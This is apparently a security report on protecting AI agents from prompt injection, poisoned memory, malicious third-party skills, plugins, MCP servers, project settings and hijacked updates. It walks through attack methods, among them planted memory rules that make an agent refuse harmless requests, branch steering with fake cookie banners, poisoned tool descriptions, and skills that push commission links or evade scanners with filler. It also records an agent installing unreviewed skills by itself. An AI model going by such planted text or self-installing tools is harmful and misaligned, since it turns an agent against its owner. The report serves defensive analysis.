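Checking the recipient's address alone isn't enough. If a thief posing as a bride writes to the photographer, the reply goes to the expected address. That reply is safe if it uses only the thief's own message and a public price list, but it leaks private information if it quotes another couple's contract. The software therefore has to track where the contents of a message came from, which an ordinary agent doesn't do.

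### Keeping strangers' text out of long-term memory

Meta's rule applies within a session, on the assumption that the session starts with a fresh context. Long-term memory undermines this assumption. If the agent saves a sentence from a malicious email as a note and loads the note a week later, the new session contains the attacker's text before the user has typed anything.

In a test on OpenClaw, Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy rule in the agent's memory. In later sessions, the agent cited the rule and refused a harmless request. An attacker could use the same method to plant a rule such as "copy all invoices to this address". Wang and colleagues describe related attacks on the document collections that agents search for background information. By the time the owner notices the effect, the source may be gone, which makes the cause hard to find.

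By default, an agent should save a note automatically only if it has read nothing but the user's own words during the session. Once other text is in the context, the software can't tell which source the model drew on when it wrote the note. The agent should then either show the user the exact wording and ask, or save the note with a label that records its source. Loading a labelled note should set the same flag as reading a stranger's email, so that the restriction on outgoing messages applies again.

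This makes the agent somewhat more forgetful. It could not save a flight time from an airline's email without asking and then use it the next day without restrictions, but the user could approve that note in a second. Recording each note's source also lets the owner delete every note that came from an email if it later turns out to be malicious.

### Separating planning from reading

A vendor can also restructure the agent so that the model that reads strangers' text never chooses the actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

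CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, calls the tools and passes questions to the quarantined model.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him the meeting is at three. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: read the channel, use the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. A malicious post in the channel may contain an instruction to delete files. But only the quarantined model reads the post, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from that model. The plan has no step for deleting files, so the agent can't delete them.

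The malicious post could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy might allow messages only to addresses from a trusted source or, as the photographer needed, allow a contract to go only to the client who signed it.

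A tag records where a value came from but can't show whether the value is correct. Bob's real address comes through the same channel as a fake one would, so the strict policy blocks both. The agent must then take the address from the user's contacts or ask the user to confirm it. CaMeL therefore limits questions to those that depend on untrusted data, but it doesn't eliminate them.

The tags can also miss some influence. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), tags that track data but not the plan's decisions are not enough for some plans. For example, a plan may be to pay a supplier if an email reports that the goods have arrived. The amount and account number come from trusted records, so their tags are clean, but whoever wrote the email still decides whether the payment happens.

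#### What the design costs

According to a summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with injection attacks, while completing a comparable share of tasks. AgentDojo suits CaMeL's design well because its tools have clear functions and the planner can predict what they return.

Controlling a computer through its screen is harder because the planner can't see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for this by having the planner write branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

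The test used 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the protection. With the protection, it completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The second figure is the basis for the paper's claim that the design keeps up to 57 percent of performance, but that claim holds only if something can recognise the successful attempt and failed attempts do no damage. On a real computer, an agent that tries five times may send five emails. For a user who wants the job done once, the more relevant result is 31 of 109, a loss of about seven in ten tasks.

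The paper also reports a gain of up to 19 percent for a small open model, from 24.4 to 29.0 percent of all tasks. But the protected version had up to three attempts at each task, while the unprotected one appears to have had only one. On its first attempt, the protected version solved about 22 percent, slightly less than the unprotected one.

Newer models would probably do better, because the results depended largely on the quality of the planner. But some tasks don't fit the design, however good the planner is. If a user says "do what the accountant's email asks", nobody can write the plan before reading the email. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes the related point that when content mixes relevant and irrelevant information, it is hard to decide in advance what the reading model may pass on.

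Some attacks also succeeded. The researchers placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the fake one and arrived at the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among actions that the plan allows. Neither of the two checks they added stopped it reliably. They had left out CaMeL's policies, which are difficult to apply to clicks. A policy can block a payment to an unknown account, but a click at a given point on the screen could have any effect.

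Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It models every path the plan could take and tests each against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and tries again. The method treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans. On a desktop, the user would at least hear about a problem before the agent was halfway through the job.

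CaMeL belongs to a wider group of designs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, whose patterns resist injection by preventing the agent from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction suits a general assistant's routine jobs but not its open-ended work. A vendor could run a daily inbox summary or a weekly invoice report from a fixed plan and keep the ordinary loop for requests that can't be planned in advance. The vendor has to build this in, since Willison notes that such designs don't help users who assemble their own mix of tools.

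### What recent tests measured

The newest comparative figures come from the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which outside content contained an attack, and ran each one ten times per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to serious harm, such as fraud or the theft of data or passwords.

None of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, and only 0.09 percent succeeded with the safeguard off. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8 percent succeeded with Auto-review and 19 percent without it.

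Several details of the test affect how far to trust the comparison. The testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. Even so, the attacks worked less well on other Claude models than on OpenAI's. Anthropic may have trained its newer models against weaknesses it had found in Opus 4.7. All models used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, so the finished products may resist more attacks than the models did in this test.

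The zeros are also less precise than they look, because the 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario resemble each other. If all 720 attempts were independent, no successes would mean that the true rate was probably below 0.4 percent. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, attacks could work in up to about 4 percent of such scenarios, and a test of this size would still have a 5 percent chance of finding none.

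Even with this uncertainty, the results are far better than those of earlier models. In the contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites, 8.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the contestants could keep trying new attacks.

### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

A test with fixed attacks measures how often a model falls for a particular set of texts. A real attacker can run the same agent at home, reword failed attempts until one works, and send the victim only that one. The success rate over all attempts is therefore a poor predictor of whether the attack that reaches the victim will succeed.

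Developers improve their defences in a similar way, so a test result can look more final than it is. Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had beaten auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across these attacks and a separate set Anthropic had never seen. On the separate set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had been given. But the new version also missed about 2 percent of the attacks the earlier one had caught, and the test ended before the attackers could respond to it.

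On August 26, 2026, twelve days after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 running in that mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one version of the attack worked in three of five runs, while another worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in a second. Rehberger cautions that these samples are small and don't give a general success rate. The attack was built for this defence, so the results mainly show that a skilled person could find a way through.

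Rehberger's finding does not contradict the zero in the Trajectory Labs test, which measured whether models obey hidden instructions. Willison (2026) first presented the finding as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction. The model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Instead, the attacker had arranged the files so that an ordinary-looking action ran hidden code, with the same result for the victim as if the model had obeyed. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, and auto mode blocked the command.

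Foerster and colleagues also call existing defences for agents that control a screen fragile, citing Nasr and colleagues' (2025) work on adaptive attacks. These defences mostly try to recognise malicious patterns, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them.

Repeating an attack helps the attacker even if the attack never changes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 percent, that chance is about 63 percent after 100 attempts. At the 0.09 percent rate of the unguarded Claude models, it is about 9 percent after 100 attempts and about 59 percent after 1,000.

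Real attack attempts aren't fully independent. If the model recognises an email as an attack, an identical copy will probably fail too, so sending 100 copies may achieve little more than sending one. An attacker who varies the approach comes closer to the success rate expected from independent attempts, and one who learns from each failure can exceed it. Dependence is a bigger problem for vendors, because a text that works on one person will probably work on many others who use the same model with the same defaults.

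### Better models or narrower permissions

The case that better models will make prompt injection manageable is stronger than it was a year ago. Attacks succeed far less often, and those that still work take more skill. Cat Wu of Anthropic said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" in the main categories that concerned it, and her colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the article on auto mode should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". If attacks become rare and difficult enough, most users might reasonably accept the remaining risk, as they do with the fraudulent emails that get past their mail program.

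Willison and Rehberger argue for limiting what the agent can reach. Willison says that a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks gets a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 percent. He is right about a determined attacker with a valuable target, but for an ordinary user who gets the same mass-produced emails as everyone else, such a filter removes most of the danger.

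His stronger argument concerns attacks that contain nothing a model could recognise as an attack. Suppose a software package's instructions say to download some files with a certain helper program before running the tests, as many real packages' instructions do. If the helper program steals data, the agent has followed a normal instruction for a normal purpose, and a careful programmer might have done the same. Even a model that perfectly separated the user's instructions from a stranger's would not prevent this, because the user asked it to follow the package's instructions. If the agent had no access to passwords and no open internet connection, the program could steal little.

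OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also supports limiting what agents may do, though OpenAI sells models. It advises companies to check separately that an agent's tasks stay within permitted bounds, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent may take.

Loose limits on an agent's actions can miss an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can put stolen data in a plausible message. Stricter limits interrupt users, who then switch them off. No limit on actions can stop a hidden instruction from making a summary false. If a seller's web page gets an agent to recommend a bad product, the agent has used only its permission to answer, so only a better model helps.

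The defaults should depend on how much damage an action could do. For reading, summarising and drafting, a vendor can reasonably rely on the model. For sending private data, spending money or deleting what the user can't restore, software should enforce the limit however well the model scores on attack tests. Before relaxing such a limit, a vendor should pay skilled attackers to spend several weeks on the complete product. The attackers should know all its defences and be free to use files and packages as well as hidden text. If they repeatedly failed, that would be much better evidence of security than a test in which no attack from a fixed set succeeded.

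## Controlling skills, plugins and project settings from third parties

A user who installs a third-party skill is asking the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Even a model that never obeyed instructions hidden in an email could obey a malicious skill, because it is designed to follow skills. Vendors therefore have to control which skills reach the model and what their scripts can access. Plugins, MCP servers and settings files inside a downloaded project raise much the same problem.

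### What happens when someone installs a skill

A skill's folder contains a text file of instructions, called SKILL.md, and any scripts and reference documents. To install the skill, the user or the agent copies the folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. Many agents first read only a short description of each skill, then load the full instructions when a task seems to need them.

Suppose a landlord installs a skill that turns photographed receipts into a spreadsheet. When she asks for her March expenses, the skill's text tells the agent to open the receipts folder and run a script. Nothing marks that text as less trustworthy than her own instructions. The script runs with the agent's permissions, so without a sandbox it can also read her tax returns and her tenants' contracts. She chose the skill for its useful description and never agreed to that access.

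An app store that signs packages and enforces permissions gives her more protection. The signature lets her phone detect whether anyone has altered the app since it was signed, and the operating system stops a receipts app from reading her contacts unless she allows it. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw checked neither a signature nor a hash (a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file) when it installed a skill. Its skills also share the agent's permissions.

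The skill format has a field where a skill's author can list tools, much like a list of permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that in at least one major agent, the list only removes the approval prompts for those tools, and the skill can still use every other tool. Of 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 used the field. The researchers estimate that 457 of those left out something the skill could do, and that 304 listed tools the skill did not need, which removed prompts for no benefit. Authors also cannot use the field to declare that a skill reads passwords.

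Plug-ins need at least as much care as skills. OpenClaw lets them inspect and block tool calls, so a malicious plug-in could become one of the agent's own checks. Even installing a plug-in can be risky. One critical advisory in the Texas A&M collection concerns a plug-in whose file paths could lead the installer outside the intended folder.

An MCP server may run on someone else's machine, where its operator can change it at any time. It sends the agent a description of each tool, and the model may treat the description as instructions. A server can be harmless when the user connects it and send a malicious description a month later. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites early research in which 7.2 percent of MCP servers were vulnerable and 5.5 percent showed tool poisoning, which usually means malicious instructions in a tool's description. Reco found that most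 of the servers it examined could both read files and reach the internet, but this doesn't show whether their authors had malicious intentions. An agent should store the descriptions the user approved and ask for approval again if they change.

### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. Attackers began uploading malicious skills there between January 27 and 29, 2026, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills* (2026). By February 2, the security company Koi had checked all 2,857 skills on the site. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of them, about one in eight, were malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

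The skills were advertised as tools for summarising YouTube videos, tracking cryptocurrency wallets or connecting to Gmail. Twenty-nine had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 were disguised as automatic updaters. Their documentation looked professional, but under "Prerequisites" it listed another program to install first.

On Windows, this program recorded keystrokes and came in a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users had to paste a command into the Terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal keychain passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents.

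Some of the six remaining skills worked without such help from the user. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, along with a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. Another was presented as a weather tool but sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

By February 16, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Their share fell from 12 percent to under 8 percent because the marketplace grew faster than the number of malicious skills. The earliest ones had been available for several days when Koi finished its first audit. Koi reported them to ClawHub for removal, but its report doesn't include removal dates or the number of people who had installed each skill.

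### What OpenClaw changed, and what still got through

OpenClaw's creator responded in early February by letting users report suspicious skills. The project then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, to scan every skill. OpenClaw says VirusTotal also uses a language model to summarise what the skill's code does. ClawHub approves a skill judged harmless, adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It repeats the scan daily, in case a clean skill turns malicious. OpenClaw acknowledged in its announcement that an instruction in ordinary language may not match any known malware, and that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

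Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two used the ClawHavoc method with a new server and a different data-stealing program. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and had no verdict for the other.

A third skill had a malicious command at the start of a file that was then padded with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Another company had exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. A marketplace can block this tactic by refusing any file its scanners can't read in full.

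The other two skills misused the agent without installing malware. One was presented as a financial adviser and instructed the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the links from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after installation. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate a token's price.

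OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1 ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. Koi and Unit 42 are not fully independent sources, since Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which lists Koi's software among its products. But both give enough technical detail for others to check their claims.

### The Yahoo Finance skill

Suwansathit and colleagues analysed in detail one of the malicious skills on ClawHub, called "yahoofinance". The skill had no financial functions, but according to its text, financial data would not work until the user installed a utility called "openclawcli".

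Once OpenClaw loaded this text, the model told the user to install the utility, as it might for any missing program. A user who trusted the agent then ran the command by hand. On a Mac, the command downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. The skill contained no malicious program, so a scan of its files would have found little to flag.

The user entered the command outside the agent, so OpenClaw's command filter never checked it. Neither a perfect allowlist nor a sandbox around the agent would have stopped it. The paper's abstract describes the attack as running "entirely within the LLM context", but in its detailed account the user executes the command.

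This type of attack is common. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examines 82 skills that hid a malicious purpose behind a harmless description, 34 of which used a malicious installation step.

Vendors could require a skill to list the other programs it needs in a fixed format, with a version and hash for each. The agent's installer would fetch those programs from known sources, and the marketplace would reject skills whose instructions send people elsewhere for them. The agent could also display a notice with the publisher and publication date whenever it has loaded a third-party skill. The landlord might hesitate if she saw that the request to open her Terminal came from an account created two days earlier.

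### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* reports that 26 percent of community skills are vulnerable. This often-quoted figure includes both malicious skills, whose authors intend harm, and skills with a weakness that could lead to harm, whose authors may be honest.

In December 2025, the researchers collected skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that list skills from public code repositories. They did not include ClawHub. Removing duplicates and unusable entries left 31,132 skills. Automated scanners looked for risky code and suspicious text and picked out 12,847 candidates, and a language model confirmed 8,126 of them as vulnerable. To check the method, two people labelled 200 skills by hand and considered 63 vulnerable. The system caught 52 of those, missed 11, and wrongly flagged eight others. The researchers estimate that the true share of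 vulnerable skills is between 23 and 30 percent.

The estimate is reasonably sound for what it measures, but its definition of "vulnerable" is broad. A skill counts as vulnerable if it uses another software package without specifying a fixed version, which is careless but may be harmless. Only 5.2 percent of skills had patterns that, according to the study, strongly suggest malicious intent, such as deliberately disguised code.

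Even that figure probably far overstates how many skills are malicious. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites a month later. Their scanners flagged 4,287, and the researchers ran each of these in a container holding fake passwords to see what it did. Of the 762 that behaved suspiciously, manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of all the skills collected. More than half of the 157 came from a single attacker.

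This count is a minimum, because each test was limited to 60 seconds and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that the scanners had cleared. Still, the corresponding share is about one-thirtieth of the share the earlier study considered strongly suspicious.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills in an old copy of the ClawHub marketplace. This count is also a minimum, because the researchers did not have time to review everything their scanners had flagged.

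### Checking a flagged skill against its project

A skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming by itself but makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this context changes scan results. The study collected 238,180 skills and found that the scanners used by two marketplaces flagged between 3.8 and 41.9 percent of the skills they examined.

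The researchers then randomly sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based analysis had flagged, and were able to examine 2,887. They used a model to assess whether each skill fit the surrounding project, based on parts of the project's documentation and code. Only 15 skills, or 0.52 percent, remained suspicious. That percentage covers only flagged skills and excludes ClawHub, whose skills had no surrounding repository to examine.

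The result is good evidence that most flags are false alarms, but 0.52 percent is probably too low an estimate of the share that deserves suspicion. The study counted a case only if the skill matched its project and the project looked suspicious, so a malicious skill placed in an innocent but unrelated project would not have counted. By another measure in the study, 121 cases, or 4.2 percent, had weak links to their project or belonged to an immature one. Two people checked 18 repositories by hand and found all of them harmless, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting 10 percent of repositories.

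Holzbauer and colleagues also found a risk that scanning a skill's text can't detect. Two marketplaces sent installers to the original GitHub repository instead of keeping their own copy. If the owner had abandoned or renamed the account, a stranger could sometimes register the old name and supply different files. This affected 121 skills in seven repositories, one of which had been downloaded 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names so nobody else could take them.

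In a different audit, which measured what skills can do, Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of 6,309 skills could run shell commands. They classified 5.4 percent as suspicious or malicious, using a scanner they had built themselves and whose flags they had not finished checking by hand. About a third of the skills with signs of malice contained hacking tools, which security testers also use. Among the skills with the most dangerous combinations of abilities, four in five showed no sign of bad intent. A marketplace that screens only for malice would approve all of these, although an attacker could use a hidden instruction in an email to turn their abilities against the owner.

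ClawHub's own verdicts cover the most skills on that marketplace. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) analyses a copy of the data from May 31, 2026, when an automated reviewer had judged 206 of 67,453 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which run the reviewer and one of its scanners. They warn that nobody has systematically checked these labels by hand.

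| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Any risky pattern | 26.1% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Patterns that strongly suggest malice | 5.2% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malice confirmed by running the skill and reviewing it | 0.16% |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
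| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | Under 8% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Suspicious or malicious, by an automated verdict | 5.4% |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 67,453 on ClawHub | Malicious, by an automated verdict | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 67,453 on ClawHub | Suspicious, by an automated verdict | 37.8% |

The fall on ClawHub from 11.9 to 0.3 percent is probably partly real, since OpenClaw had removed the ClawHavoc skills and started scanning. But the two audits used different methods, and the five skills that Unit 42 found show that the later verdicts missed some. The warnings on 37.8 percent of skills are a separate problem, because users will soon stop reading warnings that appear so often.

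### Why most flagged skills are harmless

Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 skills, 1 percent of them malicious. Its scanner detects 95 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The scanner classifies 95 percent of all skills correctly, but only 95 of the 590 skills it flags (about 16 percent) are malicious. Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1, so even with a low false-alarm rate, the scanner flags more harmless skills than malicious ones.

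A smaller share of flags is correct when malicious skills are rarer. At the 0.16 percent rate in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, about 3 percent of the same scanner's flags would be correct. In that study, 157 of 4,287 flagged skills (3.7 percent) were malicious.

The assumed scanner may also be more accurate than existing ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing scanners on 9,740 skills and found that those with fewer false alarms missed far more of the malicious skills.

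Requiring two scanners to agree before blocking a skill can make flags more reliable, but it can also miss most malicious skills. If a second scanner had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 90 malicious skills and 25 harmless ones, so 78 percent of the joint flags would be correct. In practice, scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150, while NVIDIA's scanner, which looks for risky instructions and excessive powers, had flagged 14. Blocking only the skills that both had flagged would have caught at most 14 of the 206.

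It makes more sense to treat a flag from either scanner as a reason for a closer look. Holzbauer and colleagues report that their project check costs about one cent per skill, so checking all 590 flagged skills would cost about $6. The marketplace could then run the doubtful ones in a container and have people review those that misbehave.

In this example, a clean result is more reliable than a flag, because only 5 of the 9,410 skills that passed are malicious. This is true as long as attackers don't adapt their skills to the scanner before uploading them, as whoever made the 22-megabyte file may have done.

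### Choosing the defaults for skills

The cases above give some idea of what each default can do.

| Default | What it could have stopped | What it would have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No third-party skills until the owner enables them | Infections among people who don't need extra skills | Anything the owner installs after enabling them |
| Signatures and pinned versions | A stranger replacing a skill through an abandoned repository | ClawHavoc, whose authors could have signed their own skills |
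| Enforced permissions for each skill | The weather skill that sent away the agent's configuration | The Yahoo Finance skill, which persuaded the user to run a command |
| Scanning before publication | Skills that contain known malware | The skill with 22 megabytes of filler |

Vendors should turn third-party skills off by default, because this protects the most people with the least inconvenience. An agent that comes with a few dozen reviewed skills would satisfy many owners. The setting must also stop the agent from installing skills by itself. The OpenClaw agent that Koi used in its research regularly added new skills from ClawHub before anyone checked them. An owner who wants a community skill should have to approve it on a screen that the agent can't operate.

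A skill's popularity is a poor substitute for reviewing it. Pandey and colleagues found signs of malice in 5.8 percent of the least popular skills they sampled on skillsmp.com and 6.6 percent of the most popular. On ClawHub, the rate fell from 4.6 percent in the lowest download group to 2.0 percent in the highest, but that is still high for software that can read private files.

A pinned version stays the same until the owner accepts a new one. The pin must cover both the skill and the packages it relies on. In the same audit, 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that used other packages left at least one package version unpinned. Pinning can't protect an owner from a skill that fetches its instructions from a website each time, as the false financial adviser did with its links. The marketplace could ban such skills or require a clear label. Koc and colleagues show a signing step in ClawHub's review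 process, but it was only proposed at the time.

Enforced permissions for each skill would help most with non-malicious skills that have more access than they need, but they are the hardest default to build. Once several skills are in the same context, the software can't determine which one led the model to request a tool call. A vendor can avoid this problem by running each skill in a separate session with its own sandbox. The landlord's receipts skill would get read-only access to the receipts folder and a place to save the spreadsheet, but no internet connection. This would take more computing time, and a task that needed three skills would have to pass results between three sessions.

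A skill's permissions shouldn't depend only on what its author declares, because the declarations were often wrong. Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces infer a skill's abilities from its files and manually review skills that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Their sample contained 628 such skills, a manageable number for a marketplace with paid reviewers.

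### Settings that arrive with a project

Coding agents can also take instructions and settings from the folder they work in. A team may store these files with its code so that every member gets the same MCP servers and approval rules. But anyone who downloads the project also gets the files, including a programmer who only wants to look at a stranger's code. If the agent applies the settings as soon as the programmer opens the folder, the stranger's choices take effect before the programmer types anything.

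A skill stored in a project can include a list of pre-approved tools, which the agent then uses without asking, even though the user never chose to turn off those permission prompts. A project's settings file could do more damage if the agent let it start a program or connect an MCP server. The flaw would be in the agent's design, which would give a downloaded file the same authority as the user's own settings.

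Published research on skills mentions flaws in coding tools too briefly to show how often project settings cause harm. *Do Not Mention This to the User* refers to 24 catalogued flaws in programming environments with built-in AI and to backdoors in configuration files. Holzbauer and colleagues note that Claude Code has had flaws that allowed remote code execution and revealed API keys, but they don't say whether project files were involved. Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode is more informative, because it relied on how he had arranged a project's files.

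Skills can also leave settings behind. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that writes lasting agent configuration, although the skills' instructions don't mention the script. The script never ran in their tests, so its purpose is unclear. According to Unit 42, some of the early malicious skills on ClawHub created a scheduled task that kept running after the user removed the skill. An agent should record which skill or project added each setting, and remove those settings when the user removes that skill or project.

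Agents usually protect users from a stranger's settings by asking whether they trust the project before loading its settings, because asking after a program has started is too late. "Do you trust this folder?" is too vague to answer well. The agent could instead report that the project's settings would start a certain program and allow a certain group of commands to run without approval, and let the user refuse either one.

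Many people will agree without reading, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, so the default answer should be a restricted mode in which the agent can read and edit the code but ignores any setting that starts a program, adds a server or removes a prompt. Settings that only tighten the rules can apply immediately. The programmer could work in this mode indefinitely and would have to answer the question only when she needed something it blocks.

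Some settings should never come from a project, such as the address where the agent sends its account token. Muse and OpenClaw's control panel both leaked tokens when someone else could choose that address. The agent should also store a hash of the settings the user approved and ask for approval again if they change. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a harmless project, wait for people to trust it and add a malicious setting in a later update.

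## Shipping updates, testing the defaults and meeting legal duties

Vendors depend on updates to repair installed agents, but an attacker can also use an update to deliver a malicious setting. A vendor therefore has to update its users' agents quickly without letting an attacker do the same. It also has to check that each release has the defaults its manual describes. European law now sets some of these duties.

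### Why old settings survive an upgrade

Suppose a dentist installed an agent in January, when the vendor shipped it with the sandbox off. In August the vendor turns the sandbox on by default. If her configuration file has no sandbox setting, the new version applies the new default. But if the setup wizard wrote "sandbox: off" into the file in January, the new version treats that setting as her own choice and leaves the sandbox off.

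Vendors have a good reason to keep people's choices, because an upgrade that reset everything would break the work of owners who had turned the sandbox off on purpose, and some of them would stop updating. The agent can avoid this by storing only the settings that the owner has changed. After an upgrade, it can apply the new defaults to everything else and show the owner which of their own settings are weaker than the current defaults.

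Some old permissions are too risky to carry over, such as the broad command approvals that OpenClaw 2.0 deactivated. Owners see why when the next prompt appears. The project was less strict about the flaw that let one session read another. The setting that restricts this access is loose by default, so the fix changes little for owners who never open the settings.

### How long flawed versions stay in use

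SecurityScorecard scanned for OpenClaw control panels in early February 2026, about ten days after the January 29 release, and found that 78 percent of active panels (roughly 18,300) still had an older title. Most of these were probably running old code. Because new installations also have the new title, fewer than 22 percent of existing owners had updated.

If the share of old panels keeps falling at that pace, it is 0.78^(t/10) after t days, and half the panels are still old after four weeks. This formula assumes that every owner eventually updates, which is unlikely. In Censys's data on business products, the share of the oldest versions barely changed in more than two years. The last column below therefore assumes that 40 percent of owners never update.

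| Days after the fix | Old code if everyone updates eventually | Old code if 40 percent never do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 78% | 78% |
| 30 | 47% | 55% |
| 90 | 11% | 41% |

The February scan fits both columns equally well, and only a later scan with the same method could distinguish between them. An attacker in May would have nearly four times as many targets in one case as in the other.

### The Cline release of February 17

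Delaying updates can protect users when an attacker gains control of a vendor's release channel, as happened to Cline. According to the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's developers set up a model on December 21, 2025, to sort problem reports on GitHub and gave it access to a shell. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and so try to steer the model.

The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared a cache (stored files that speed up later jobs) with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. Someone who controlled the sorting job could plant files in the cache, which the release job would then load. The release job had access to the tokens for publishing new versions.

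The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published his findings on February 9, and then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes. The developers also began replacing their tokens, but they deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. The management page they checked afterwards showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

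Eight days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added instruction to install the latest OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version at 11:23, and OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* records that the company marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later.

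LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Downloads can outnumber machines because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day, so the number of affected developers could be well below the 4,000 in the headline.

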